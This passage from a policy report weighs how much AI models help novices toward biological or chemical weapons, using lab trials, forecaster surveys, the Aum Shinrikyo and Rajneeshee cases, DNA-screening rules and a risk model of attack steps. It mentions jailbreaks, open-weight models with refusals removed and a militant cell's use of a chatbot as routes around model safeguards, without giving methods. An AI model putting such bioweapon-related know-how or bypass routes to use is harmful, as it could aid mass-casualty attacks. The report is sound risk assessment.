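Only nine people finished in all, so a few different outcomes could have changed the main result. If two more people had finished in the AI group and two fewer in the other, AI would have appeared to double the success rate. The 95 per cent range for the ratio of the AI group's success rate to the other group's runs from 0.24 to 2.62, so the result is compatible with AI cutting a novice's chances to about a quarter or multiplying them by more than two and a half.

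Hong and colleagues designed their trial expecting about 19 per cent of participants to complete the tasks without AI and 40 per cent with it. The tasks were much harder than expected, and so few people finished that a trial of this size would detect a doubling of the odds of success only 36 per cent of the time, and a tripling 73 per cent of the time.

The researchers also combined the data from all five tasks in one statistical model. They estimated that AI multiplies a novice's chance of success at a typical task of this kind by 1.42, with a 95 per cent range of 0.74 to 2.62. They put the probability that AI helps at all at 85.5 per cent. They chose this analysis after seeing the results, which makes it less reliable than one planned in advance, but several other versions of the model gave similar estimates.

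Because the models had no classifiers, the figure of 1.42 also roughly measures how much help a perfect classifier would withhold. If the figure is right, blocking all of the AI's help would cut the number of novices who succeed at a typical task by about 30 per cent. That reduction is worthwhile, but most of the novices who would succeed with the AI's help would still succeed without it.

Small gains could compound over a long project. If AI multiplied the chance of success by 1.4 at each of three unrelated steps, it would multiply the chance of completing all three by about 2.7. The trial gives little sign of this. In the same statistical model, the estimated gain for the whole core sequence was a factor of only 1.32, with a range of 0.69 to 2.35.

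### What forecasters had expected

The result surprised most people who tried to predict it. Parry, Williams and colleagues, in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, surveyed 30 superforecasters (people with a record of accurate predictions), 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists. The median forecast was that 12 per cent of participants would complete the core tasks without AI and 27 per cent with it.

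The superforecasters came closest, expecting 8 per cent of novices to succeed with only the internet and 16 per cent with AI. The virologists were furthest out, at 30 and 40 per cent, so people who do this work for a living greatly underestimated how hard beginners would find it. Yet the virologists expected AI to multiply the success rate by only about 1.3, close to the 1.42 that Hong and colleagues later estimated, while the superforecasters expected it to double.

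The forecasters also estimated the chance that people would cause a disease outbreak in 2028, by accident or on purpose, with at least 100,000 deaths or a trillion dollars in damage. After they learned the results of the trial, the median estimate fell from 0.3 to 0.2 per cent. Of the 65 who answered again, 26 lowered their estimate, 30 kept it the same and nine raised it. For a hypothetical future trial in which 25 per cent of novices succeeded with AI and 5 per cent without it, they put the risk at 0.7 per cent. So they thought that novices' laboratory skills mattered, but that a fivefold increase in their success rate would only roughly double the risk.

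### Why good answers didn't produce good experiments

Models that outscored virologists on written tests gave beginners little help in the laboratory. Hong and colleagues suggest that this is partly because experts write the questions for such tests. A novice may ask a vaguer question than an expert would, and then follow advice that an expert would recognise as wrong.

The records of the trial support this. People with AI got clear instructions for growing cells but had trouble assembling DNA, where they needed the models to analyse genetic sequences and recommend the right materials. The models often got both wrong. People with AI first requested materials sooner than those without it, but were no more likely to request the correct ones.

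Using the models more didn't clearly help either. Some participants barely used them, and 40 per cent never uploaded a picture, although the models could have examined photographs of their experiments. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource. From the second week to the last, people without AI became more convinced that it would have helped them, while those who had it became less impressed by it.

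Participants may have got less from the models than a determined attacker would. They were paid by the hour, with a bonus for finishing the trial, and they weren't allowed to study the subject at home. A terrorist could practise with the models for months before starting work. On the other hand, the trial gave participants a fully equipped laboratory, simplified some of the tasks, and never required them to join the separate parts into one project.

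### The smaller laboratory studies

*Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues, 2025) describes a pilot with ten employees of Los Alamos National Laboratory who had never worked in a biology laboratory. They had three days to put a harmless gene into bacteria and get the bacteria to make a protein. Five could use OpenAI's o1 model as well as the internet, and the other five had only the internet.

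Three people with AI and one without it completed the work on the first attempt. After a second attempt, the totals were four with AI and three without. A chemical test then found the protein in samples from three people in the AI group and two in the other.

These differences are too small to mean much. If AI made no difference and the same four people would have finished at the first attempt anyway, random assignment alone would put at least three of them in the AI group about a quarter of the time. Experts also advised anyone who got stuck, which probably brought the groups' results closer together. Romero-Severson and colleagues concede that their task was a poor test of uplift, because most people could eventually do it without AI.

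The pilot is more useful for what the researchers saw people do. In early sessions, volunteers used a version of ChatGPT with vision and voice features. Its instructions repeatedly included pressing a red button on equipment that had none, which confused the volunteers. A trained technician would have ignored that advice. Switching to o1 seemed to solve this, but o1's long answers slowed people down.

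The UK AI Security Institute is more positive about the help novices get. In December 2025 it said that novices in its internal studies had succeeded at hard laboratory tasks when they had a language model, and that those who consulted the model more were more likely to succeed. It gave no success rates and didn't say how similar people had done without AI, so the uplift is unknown. Persistence may also explain the link between use and success, since a persistent person will probably ask more questions and finish more experiments. Hong and colleagues found no clear link in their own data, though they couldn't rule one out.

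The institute did publish a comparison for written work, in which non-experts using AI had 4.7 times the odds of writing a workable protocol for recovering a virus as people with only the internet (95 per cent range 2.8 to 7.9). Laboratory staff have confirmed that some AI-written protocols work. The increase in odds is close to the one Zhang and colleagues found on written questions, and much larger than any in the Active Site trial. A novice with a workable protocol evidently still has most of the difficult work to do.

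### Would newer models do better?

The help might carry over, but no public laboratory trial shows that it does. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a September review, still describes the evidence on laboratory tasks as mixed and lists a lack of tacit knowledge and experimental skill among the main barriers for non-experts.

There are good reasons to expect some improvement. Several of the failures in the Active Site trial came from wrong answers about sequences and materials, which better models could correct even if users' manual skills stayed the same. Hong and colleagues mention specialised biology systems that already make fewer such errors. Models are also getting better at interpreting photographs. In mid-2025 the UK AI Security Institute saw them outperform experts for the first time at diagnosing laboratory problems from a picture and a question. People are also learning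 to use the models, and a novice in 2026 may think to send a photograph when many of the participants in 2025 did not.

The forecasters expect slow progress. After seeing the results, they predicted that 7 per cent of novices with AI would complete the core tasks if the trial were repeated in 2026, and 11 per cent in 2030. They had just overestimated the models, so they may have overcorrected. Parry and colleagues note that most forecasters have recently underestimated how fast AI would improve on written tests.

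Repeating the trial often enough to keep up with new models would be difficult. In an article for METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, one of the trial's authors says that it cost $1.9 million and took four people more than a year. Four new frontier models came out while it was running. He proposes a trial about every six months, with quicker written tests of each model in between. If a trial then showed that a closed model was more dangerous than expected, the provider could strengthen its safeguards. He points out that this works only for releases that a company can reverse, so the result would come too late for an open-weight model.

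Open-weight models have probably caught up with the closed models of mid-2025, so the Active Site trial is a reasonable guide to what a novice could now get from a downloaded model with its refusals removed. It is a much poorer guide to what safeguards on the best closed models keep from users, because those models are more than a year newer than those in the trial and nobody has published a test of how much the newer models help in a laboratory.

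### Do trained people gain more?

Novices may be the wrong people to test, because someone with a degree in biology already has much of the manual skill the novices lacked and may need help with only one or two unfamiliar steps. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* suggests that experts in neighbouring fields could use AI to fill gaps in their knowledge.

The evidence that AI helps experts more comes mostly from written work. Anthropic found that Mythos 5 gave more help to people with more expertise, and Hong and colleagues cite demonstrations in which AI systems helped trained researchers work faster. In their own trial, people with more biology experience didn't gain noticeably more from AI. But everyone in it was close to a beginner, so the comparison couldn't show how much AI would help a postdoctoral researcher.

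A trial with trained people would be harder to run. According to the METR article, experts are difficult to recruit, and success is harder to define for original research than for an established procedure. Experts also differ from one another far more than novices do, so two small groups may be badly matched. Researchers could instead have each person do one task with AI and a similar one without it, with half of them using AI first, and compare each person's two results.

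Whether novices or experts matter more also depends on how many of each would attempt an attack. Suppose that AI raises everybody's chance of success by 40 per cent. A novice's chance might rise from 1 in 1,000 to 1.4 in 1,000, and a trained biologist's from 100 in 1,000 to 140 in 1,000. AI then adds as much danger by helping one biologist as by helping 100 novices. Novices certainly outnumber trained biologists by more than 100 to 1 in the world, but nobody knows how many people in either group want to commit mass murder and would persist with a long technical project. Past terrorist programmes included scientists, so the number isn't zero among trained people.

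If trained people do gain more, trials with novices will reveal the danger late, because people with some training will probably have been able to build a virus with AI's help for a while before a beginner can. Safeguards like Anthropic's biology classifier, which is aimed mainly at novices, would also be less useful, since a biologist with a respectable job is more likely than a novice to get past the classifier or be exempted from it.

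### Is tacit knowledge overrated?

The best evidence that people can learn laboratory skills without a mentor comes from the group in the Active Site trial that had the internet but no AI. Hong and colleagues had expected growing cells to be difficult because people traditionally learn it from a mentor, yet 55 per cent of this group taught themselves to do it. Video may explain some of this, since it can show a movement that is hard to describe.

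A low success rate is also less reassuring when an organisation can try several recruits. Success in the trial seems to have come from a small number of able people. If success at assembling DNA were unrelated to success at producing the virus, we would expect fewer than two of the 76 people in the internet group to manage both, but five did. About 6 per cent of all participants completed the core tasks, so a group of ten similar novices would have a little under an even chance of including at least one person who could, with or without AI.

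But making a weapon would be much harder than completing these tasks. Most participants failed at four of the six measures in the table, despite having all the equipment they needed and no fear of arrest. Active Site says that the virus they made is generally considered simpler to build than influenza, and it can't reproduce by itself, which makes it safer to work with. People making a dangerous virus would have to protect themselves from it. Lack of tacit skill wasn't the only obstacle, however. Most people failed to assemble DNA partly because they chose the wrong materials, which is the kind of mistake a better model could prevent.

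An attacker who lacks manual skill might also get somebody else to do the laboratory work. *From Protocol to Pipette* (2026), which compares the Active Site trial with the written one by Zhang and colleagues, describes a novice who designs an experiment with AI and then has trained staff or a cloud laboratory carry it out. A cloud laboratory is a company that runs experiments to order, largely with robots. The barriers that stopped novices in the Active Site trial would then mostly disappear, and the large gains seen on paper would matter more. Nobody seems to have tested this route with human participants. The laboratory company could, however, ask who the customer is and what the experiment is for, as DNA suppliers can before they fill an order.

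## What else stands in a terrorist's way, and how much do safeguards add?

In the early 1990s the Japanese doomsday cult Aum Shinrikyo repeatedly released what it hoped were biological weapons in and around Tokyo, but as far as anyone knows they made nobody ill. The cult had millions of dollars, and its head of biological weapons had studied virology at doctoral level. AI safeguards did not exist then, so other obstacles defeated it. A terrorist who gets past a model's safeguards today, or downloads a model that has none, still faces most of those obstacles, so safeguards prevent an attack only when the other obstacles would not have stopped it.

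### Why Aum's biological weapons failed

Much of what outsiders know about Aum Shinrikyo's biological weapons programme comes from a team led by Richard Danzig, a former US Navy secretary, who interviewed key members, some of them on death row. Bleek's *Revisiting Aum Shinrikyo* summarises the findings. The cult turned to mass murder after a humiliating defeat in Japan's 1990 elections. It first tried to make botulinum toxin, and sprayed large volumes of liquid from trucks near American naval bases, Narita airport and the Japanese parliament. Mice exposed to the liquid had shown no ill effects, and neither did a member who reportedly fell into a tank of it. Two years later the cult switched to anthrax, which also failed.

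Aum probably never had a harmful microbe. The Strategist's *Aum Shinrikyo’s legacy of toxic terror* blames crude production methods for the toxin being harmless, but Bleek thinks the cult more likely failed to obtain or isolate the right bacteria. Aum's anthrax was a strain used in vaccines. Even with a dangerous strain, he argues, the cult would probably have struggled to grow enough, its members would almost certainly have exposed themselves, and its crude sprayers would have sickened few other people.

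Aum lacked a good strain partly because it wanted to keep its work secret. It decided not to order from legitimate culture collections, which supply microbes to laboratories, presumably because the police could have traced the order after an attack. It may have made an exception for a collection in South America. The decision suggests that suppliers who keep records can hinder attackers without refusing any orders, because the fear of discovery pushes attackers towards worse sources.

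The cult was also badly organised. It took up projects on the whims of its leader, Shoko Asahara, and began mass production without evidence that its material was dangerous. Its scientists had already tested the liquid on mice and released it anyway, so a chatbot's advice to check first might not have stopped them. Asahara concluded that the Americans had exaggerated the danger of bioterrorism to make groups like his waste their time.

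### Why sarin worked better

On 20 March 1995 Aum released sarin, a nerve agent, on the Tokyo underground. Thirteen people died and more than 5,500 were injured, according to Zanders's *Assessing the Risk of Chemical and Biological Weapons Proliferation to Terrorists*.

The same leader, money and recruits had produced nothing harmful in biology, so general resources can't explain the difference. *Cult Demonstrates Chemical Terrorism Threat* (CNAS, 2011) reports Danzig's explanation that growing bacteria takes a "hands-on feel", whereas a trained chemist can follow a recipe. If he is right, written instructions help someone making a chemical weapon more than someone growing a pathogen.

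The attack could have been much worse. Aum expected a police raid, so it prepared the sarin in a hurry, and the result was impure. Although the police did not prevent the attack, the threat of a raid probably saved lives.

### The Rajneeshee poisonings

Followers of the Indian guru Rajneesh carried out a simpler attack in Oregon in 1984. They contaminated salad bars with salmonella as practice for a plan to keep voters at home during a county election. The attack killed nobody, but *A large community outbreak of salmonellosis caused by intentional contamination* reports 751 patients, most of them connected with ten restaurants, in two waves that September and October.

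A lack of information, materials or skill did little to limit this group. It had a clinical laboratory on its compound, where investigators later found a vial of the same strain. The death toll was low because the group chose a microbe that rarely kills, and it wanted to make voters sick rather than kill them. AI would have added little to what the group could already do, so a model's refusal to help would have prevented little.

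The table compares the three efforts. Its last column is a judgement about current models, based on the trials and cases in earlier sections.

| Obstacle | Aum's biological weapons | Aum's sarin | Rajneeshee poisonings | What AI could change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Information | Incomplete | Good enough | Good enough | It could supply much of it |
| Materials | Probably no harmful strain | Obtained | Obtained | Very little directly |
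| Skill | Too little experience with bacteria | Enough to make the agent | Enough | It could advise, but not do the manual work |
| Organisation | Careless and impatient | Better | Good enough | It could help plan and check the work |
| Secrecy | Limited the choice of suppliers | Fear of a raid rushed the attack | Held for months | It could replace some helpers, but might leave logs |

AI could therefore help most with information, but a lack of information was not clearly the deciding obstacle in any of these cases. AI's advice also has to be right, and a SecureBio and RAND analysis listed in Homeland Security Newswire's *Our Picks* found that the advice was often wrong in Active Site's laboratory trial.

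Three cases are too few to predict what the next group will do, and it might be less careless than Aum. *A review of the question of WMD terrorism* (2019) recalls that after the Tokyo attack, several senior public figures and political scientists predicted that terrorists would cause mass casualties with such weapons within five or ten years. They were wrong, but the years since then without such an attack are weaker evidence of safety than they seem. If the yearly chance of a catastrophic biological attack were 0.3 per cent, the chance of seeing none in 31 years would be 91 per cent. If the yearly chance were five times as high, at 1.5 per cent, the chance of seeing none would still be 63 per cent.

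### Screening DNA orders

Aum had to find a microbe in nature or in somebody's collection. Scientists can now build some viruses from made-to-order pieces of DNA, which gives an attacker another source but also lets governments intervene when the DNA is ordered. If screening flags an order, the supplier looks into the customer, their institution and the intended use before deciding whether to make the DNA.

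Companies began screening DNA orders voluntarily. In 2002 scientists showed that they could make poliovirus by chemical synthesis, and by the middle of the decade private firms had developed screening software, according to *The Evolution of the United States Nucleic Acid Screening Policies* (Epstein, Williams and Sharkey, 2026). Many suppliers now follow a shared industry protocol. But Gammack, whose own company sells DNA, points out in *It’s Not Safe to Leave Biosecurity to the Honor System* that a supplier who skips the checks saves money and may win the order.

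The US government first used its research funding to change this. A framework from April 2024 required researchers, as a condition of federal life sciences grants, to buy from suppliers who screen, as ASPR's *2024 OSTP Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening* explains. In May 2025 an executive order told officials to revise or replace the framework. The replacement came out on 5 November 2026, 15 months after the order's deadline, and takes full effect in October 2027.

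According to NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?*, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) will write the screening standards and test both the screening software and the suppliers, who vouched for themselves under the old framework. The new policy also requires suppliers to verify their customers, keep records for at least eight years and report suspicious orders. It covers benchtop synthesisers, which make DNA in the buyer's laboratory. These machines must not run any job that approved software hasn't authorised. A researcher who breaks the rules can lose federal funding for up to five years, and the violation can count against the whole institution.

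However, a terrorist is unlikely to have a federal grant, and the policy doesn't bind private laboratories, companies or individuals, or suppliers who sell only to them. Its main value against terrorism is indirect, because a supplier who has to screen orders from universities may find it easier to screen everyone. *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (王, 2026), a Chinese account of an article in Science, reports that Kevin Esvelt of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology hopes for this effect but thinks the wording leaves loopholes. Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins University adds that the policy applies only in the United States and doesn't cover synthesisers already in use or ways of altering a pathogen that don't start with synthetic DNA.

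Two bills in Congress would go further. Tom Cotton introduced the Senate bill, S. 3741, in January 2026. It would direct the Commerce Department to make suppliers screen both orders and customers (Bergeson and Hutton, 2026, *Senate Bill Would Establish Federal Biotechnology Security Framework*). The *Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act* (U.S. Senate), as the bill is titled, treats screening as a stopgap while the government develops a broader system. The House bill, H.R. 10197, dates from 31 August and was still in committee (PolicySoup, 2026, *H.R. 10197 (119th)*). Neither bill had become law by late 2026, and each will have to be reintroduced if it doesn't pass before the new Congress meets in January 2027.

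Support for such a law is unusually broad. Large American suppliers have endorsed one, and scientists, security experts and former White House officials called for mandatory screening in GEN's *Open Letter* (2026). Hopkins (2026) argues in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point* that an American law may also lead companies abroad to adopt screening to keep their access to the American market, and notes similar efforts in Britain, the European Union and New Zealand.

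Screening's great advantage over AI safeguards is that it works whatever model the attacker used, including a downloaded one that nobody monitors. But AI may weaken it. Gammack warns that software that looks for known sequences may miss a redesigned one that keeps its dangerous function. Screening would also not have hindered Aum or the Rajneeshees, because they used existing microbes.

### Controls on chemicals

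Chemical weapons and bombs need ingredients that governments can regulate more directly. The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, requires its members to ban chemical weapons on their territory and to declare production of listed chemicals, and international inspectors check many of the plants. The Australia Group, an informal association of exporting countries, coordinates export licences for the ingredients, called precursors. European Union rules bar members of the public from buying some explosives precursors above set concentrations without a licence, and require sellers to report suspicious purchases within 24 hours.

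These controls work best for chemicals with few other uses. Many precursors are also used to make pesticides, plastics or cleaning products, so regulators can't simply ban them, and businesses can buy chemicals that private individuals can't. Aum bought its chemicals through companies it controlled, and Japan had no specific law against making sarin until after the Tokyo attack. A group that could afford to set up a convincing business could still try this today, but it would have to keep deceiving suppliers who are supposed to report anything suspicious.

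### What the police can do

The Japanese police had several chances to stop Aum. In 1990 they arrested three of its leaders for a fraudulent land purchase, without knowing that the cult was building a chemical weapons plant on the land. Aum expected a raid, so it dismantled its weapons facilities and didn't resume serious biological work until 1992. The arrests, though for an ordinary crime, had set the programme back about two years. In 1993 neighbours complained about a foul smell and a strange substance falling from a cult building. The police took samples but didn't test them until after the attack on the underground.

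The Rajneeshees were also caught indirectly. CHDS's *Rajneeshee Bioterror Attack* reports that health officials had considered deliberate poisoning but thought it unlikely, and that the cause became clear only when the FBI investigated the group for other crimes. Groups that plan mass murder often commit lesser crimes first. Bleek concludes that the police should respond firmly to those crimes, since Aum grew bolder each time it got away with something.

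A large project gives the police more to notice than a small one because it involves more purchases, premises and people who may talk. AI could give them less to notice if it lets two people do the work of ten. The missile cell in Yemen that used Claude in place of programmers had to trust fewer recruits. But a closed model's provider could notice the project and report it.

Homeland Security Newswire's *Enhancing Border Biosecurity in the Age of AI-Enabled Biology* reports that American border agents can seize suspicious biological material but have no standard procedure for identifying it. Some unlicensed laboratories have operated until someone found them by accident. The Bipartisan Commission on Biodefense believes the United States is also not fully prepared to work out who was responsible after a biological attack. That weakens deterrence, at least for groups that hope to survive and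 escape punishment.

### What forecasters think the safeguards are worth

In 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute asked 46 experts in biology and biosecurity, and 22 superforecasters, how likely it was that people would cause an epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths in 2028. It also asked how their answers would change if AI reached certain abilities, and if governments and companies took certain precautions. The table shows the median expert's answers, from *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*.

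| What the experts assumed | Chance in 2028, in per cent |
|---|---|
| Nothing in particular | 0.3 |
| AI matches a top team of virologists at solving laboratory problems on paper | 1.5 |
| AI enables half of non-experts to make influenza virus | 1.25 |
| The same, with model safeguards and compulsory DNA screening | 0.4 |

In the influenza scenario, the precautions removed about nine-tenths of the risk that AI had added. A fall in the annual risk from 1.25 to 0.4 per cent would prevent at least 850 deaths a year on average, even if each such epidemic killed only 100,000 people. This is the most favourable published estimate of what safeguards could achieve, but the experts assumed both protection against jailbreaks and a requirement that frontier models be closed. No such requirement exists. With capable open-weight models available, the experts would presumably have expected a smaller reduction.

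The estimate also combines the AI safeguards with DNA screening, so it can't show how much either would do alone. If screening accounts for most of the drop, model safeguards might add far less than the drop suggests.

One of the assumed abilities already existed. The institute and SecureBio found that OpenAI's o3 could match the top team of virologists in April 2025, which most participants had not expected until after 2030. Taken literally, the median expert's answers therefore put the yearly risk at 1.5 per cent. But in Parry and colleagues' later survey for the same institute, the median was only 0.3 per cent before the laboratory results and 0.2 per cent after them. The two surveys had different participants and slightly different questions, but the later answers suggest that high scores on a written test raise the risk less than the first group had thought.

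Both surveys imply that novices with real laboratory skill would be a serious danger. Parry and colleagues' forecasters put the risk at 1.3 per cent if half of novices could complete the core laboratory tasks, nearly the same as the 1.25 per cent in the earlier influenza scenario.

The forecasters behind these medians disagreed widely. In the later survey, before the laboratory results were known, a quarter of them put the risk at 0.005 per cent or less and another quarter at 1 per cent or more, a 200-fold difference. The 15 people who best predicted those results gave a median of 0.18 per cent before the results were known and 0.10 per cent afterwards. Their record is a reason to give their estimates some extra weight, but predicting how students will do in a laboratory is a different task from predicting mass murder. All these figures also include accidents, such as a leak from a research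 laboratory, which no chatbot safeguard is designed to prevent.

### From attempt to harm

Dividing an attack into steps makes the effect of a safeguard easier to see. The numbers below are invented. Each is the chance that a group completes a step, given that it has completed the earlier ones.

| Step | Without the safeguard | With it |
|---|---|---|
| Produces a sound plan | 40% | 20% |
| Gets the materials | 30% | 30% |
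| Makes a working weapon | 10% | 10% |
| Avoids arrest until it is ready | 50% | 50% |
| Releases the weapon effectively | 20% | 20% |
| Completes all five | 0.12% | 0.06% |

The expected number of successful attacks in a year is

N × p₁ × p₂ × p₃ × p₄ × p₅

where *N* is the number of groups that try and each *p* is the chance of completing one step. If ten groups try each year, there will be one success every 83 years on average without the safeguard, and one every 167 years with it. Halving the chance at any step halves the product, so halving the chance of getting materials would do exactly as much good as halving the chance of a sound plan. A safeguard can therefore be valuable even though it affects only one step and often fails there.

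Multiplying the average chance of success at each step gives the wrong answer when the groups differ in skill. Suppose nine of the ten groups are novices with a 10 per cent chance at each of the five steps, and the tenth is a skilled group with a 50 per cent chance at each. The average chance at every step is 14 per cent, and multiplying the averages gives one success in about 1,860 years. But the skilled group alone has about a 3 per cent chance of completing all five steps, so the true figure is one success in about 32 years. Multiplying the averages underestimates the risk because a group that gets past one obstacle is more likely than the others to get past the next.

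If the safeguard halves the novices' chance of a sound plan but doesn't affect the skilled group, it reduces the total risk by about 0.1 per cent. If it also halves the skilled group's chance, it halves the total risk. The share of people blocked when they ask for dangerous help is therefore a poor measure of protection if those who get through are the most competent. In reality, there may be enough novices for them to matter more than they do in this example.

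A determined group can also repeat a failed step or choose another weapon, as Aum did when it gave up on biology and turned to sarin. A safeguard that diverts a group from starting an epidemic to carrying out a chemical attack saves many lives, but it doesn't prevent an attack altogether.

### Resilience or nonproliferation?

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, argue in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) that governments should focus on resilience instead of restricting who can use powerful AI. By resilience they mean making society better able to prevent, withstand and recover from harm, whichever model an attacker uses. They think restrictions will be very hard to enforce as capable models become cheaper to build. They also think restrictions would concentrate AI in a few companies, which would reduce competition and make each company's mistakes more dangerous.

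They also doubt that a model is the right place for the main defence, because it often lacks information about what its answer is for. A fraudulent email can have the same wording as an honest one, so an email filter that checks the sender and the link may be better able to stop it than the model that wrote it. Similarly, a DNA company can see what a customer is trying to buy, which a chatbot often can't.

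Kapoor also contributed to *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (2024), which found that many studies of AI's biological risks were speculative or limited in their methods. Evidence from written trials has become much stronger since then, but laboratory evidence remains thin. The case for resilience holds even if AI is dangerous. Gronvall wants more money for vaccines and hospital preparedness, which would help against an epidemic whether it came from a terrorist, a laboratory accident or nature.

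Resilience also reduces harm however skilled the attackers are and whatever tools they use, which no safeguard on a closed model can do. A vaccine that halves the deaths from an epidemic does so whether novices or experts caused it, and whether they used Claude, a downloaded model or no AI at all.

Safeguards provide some of the time needed to build defences, but DNA screening shows how slowly governments can act. Nearly 25 years after scientists synthesised poliovirus, the United States still has no law requiring every supplier of synthetic DNA to screen orders. Even the narrower rule for federally funded researchers will take full effect only 29 months after the executive order. If open-weight models match closed ones within four to eight months, the safeguards on any one closed model provide between about a seventh and just over a quarter of those 29 months.

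But even a short delay has some value while the defences are unfinished. Narayanan and Kapoor's email example suits their argument because email filters already exist. No comparable defence could protect the public from a new virus on the day it appeared, so abandoning the safeguards in favour of resilience would leave a gap in protection until one existed.

The two approaches compete less for money than the debate suggests, because AI companies pay for their own classifiers, while governments pay for vaccines, hospital preparation and most of the police work. They may compete more for political attention if ministers believe AI companies already have the problem under control. NIST has less than a year to write the new screening standards and start testing suppliers, and the policy makes that work "subject to the availability of funding".
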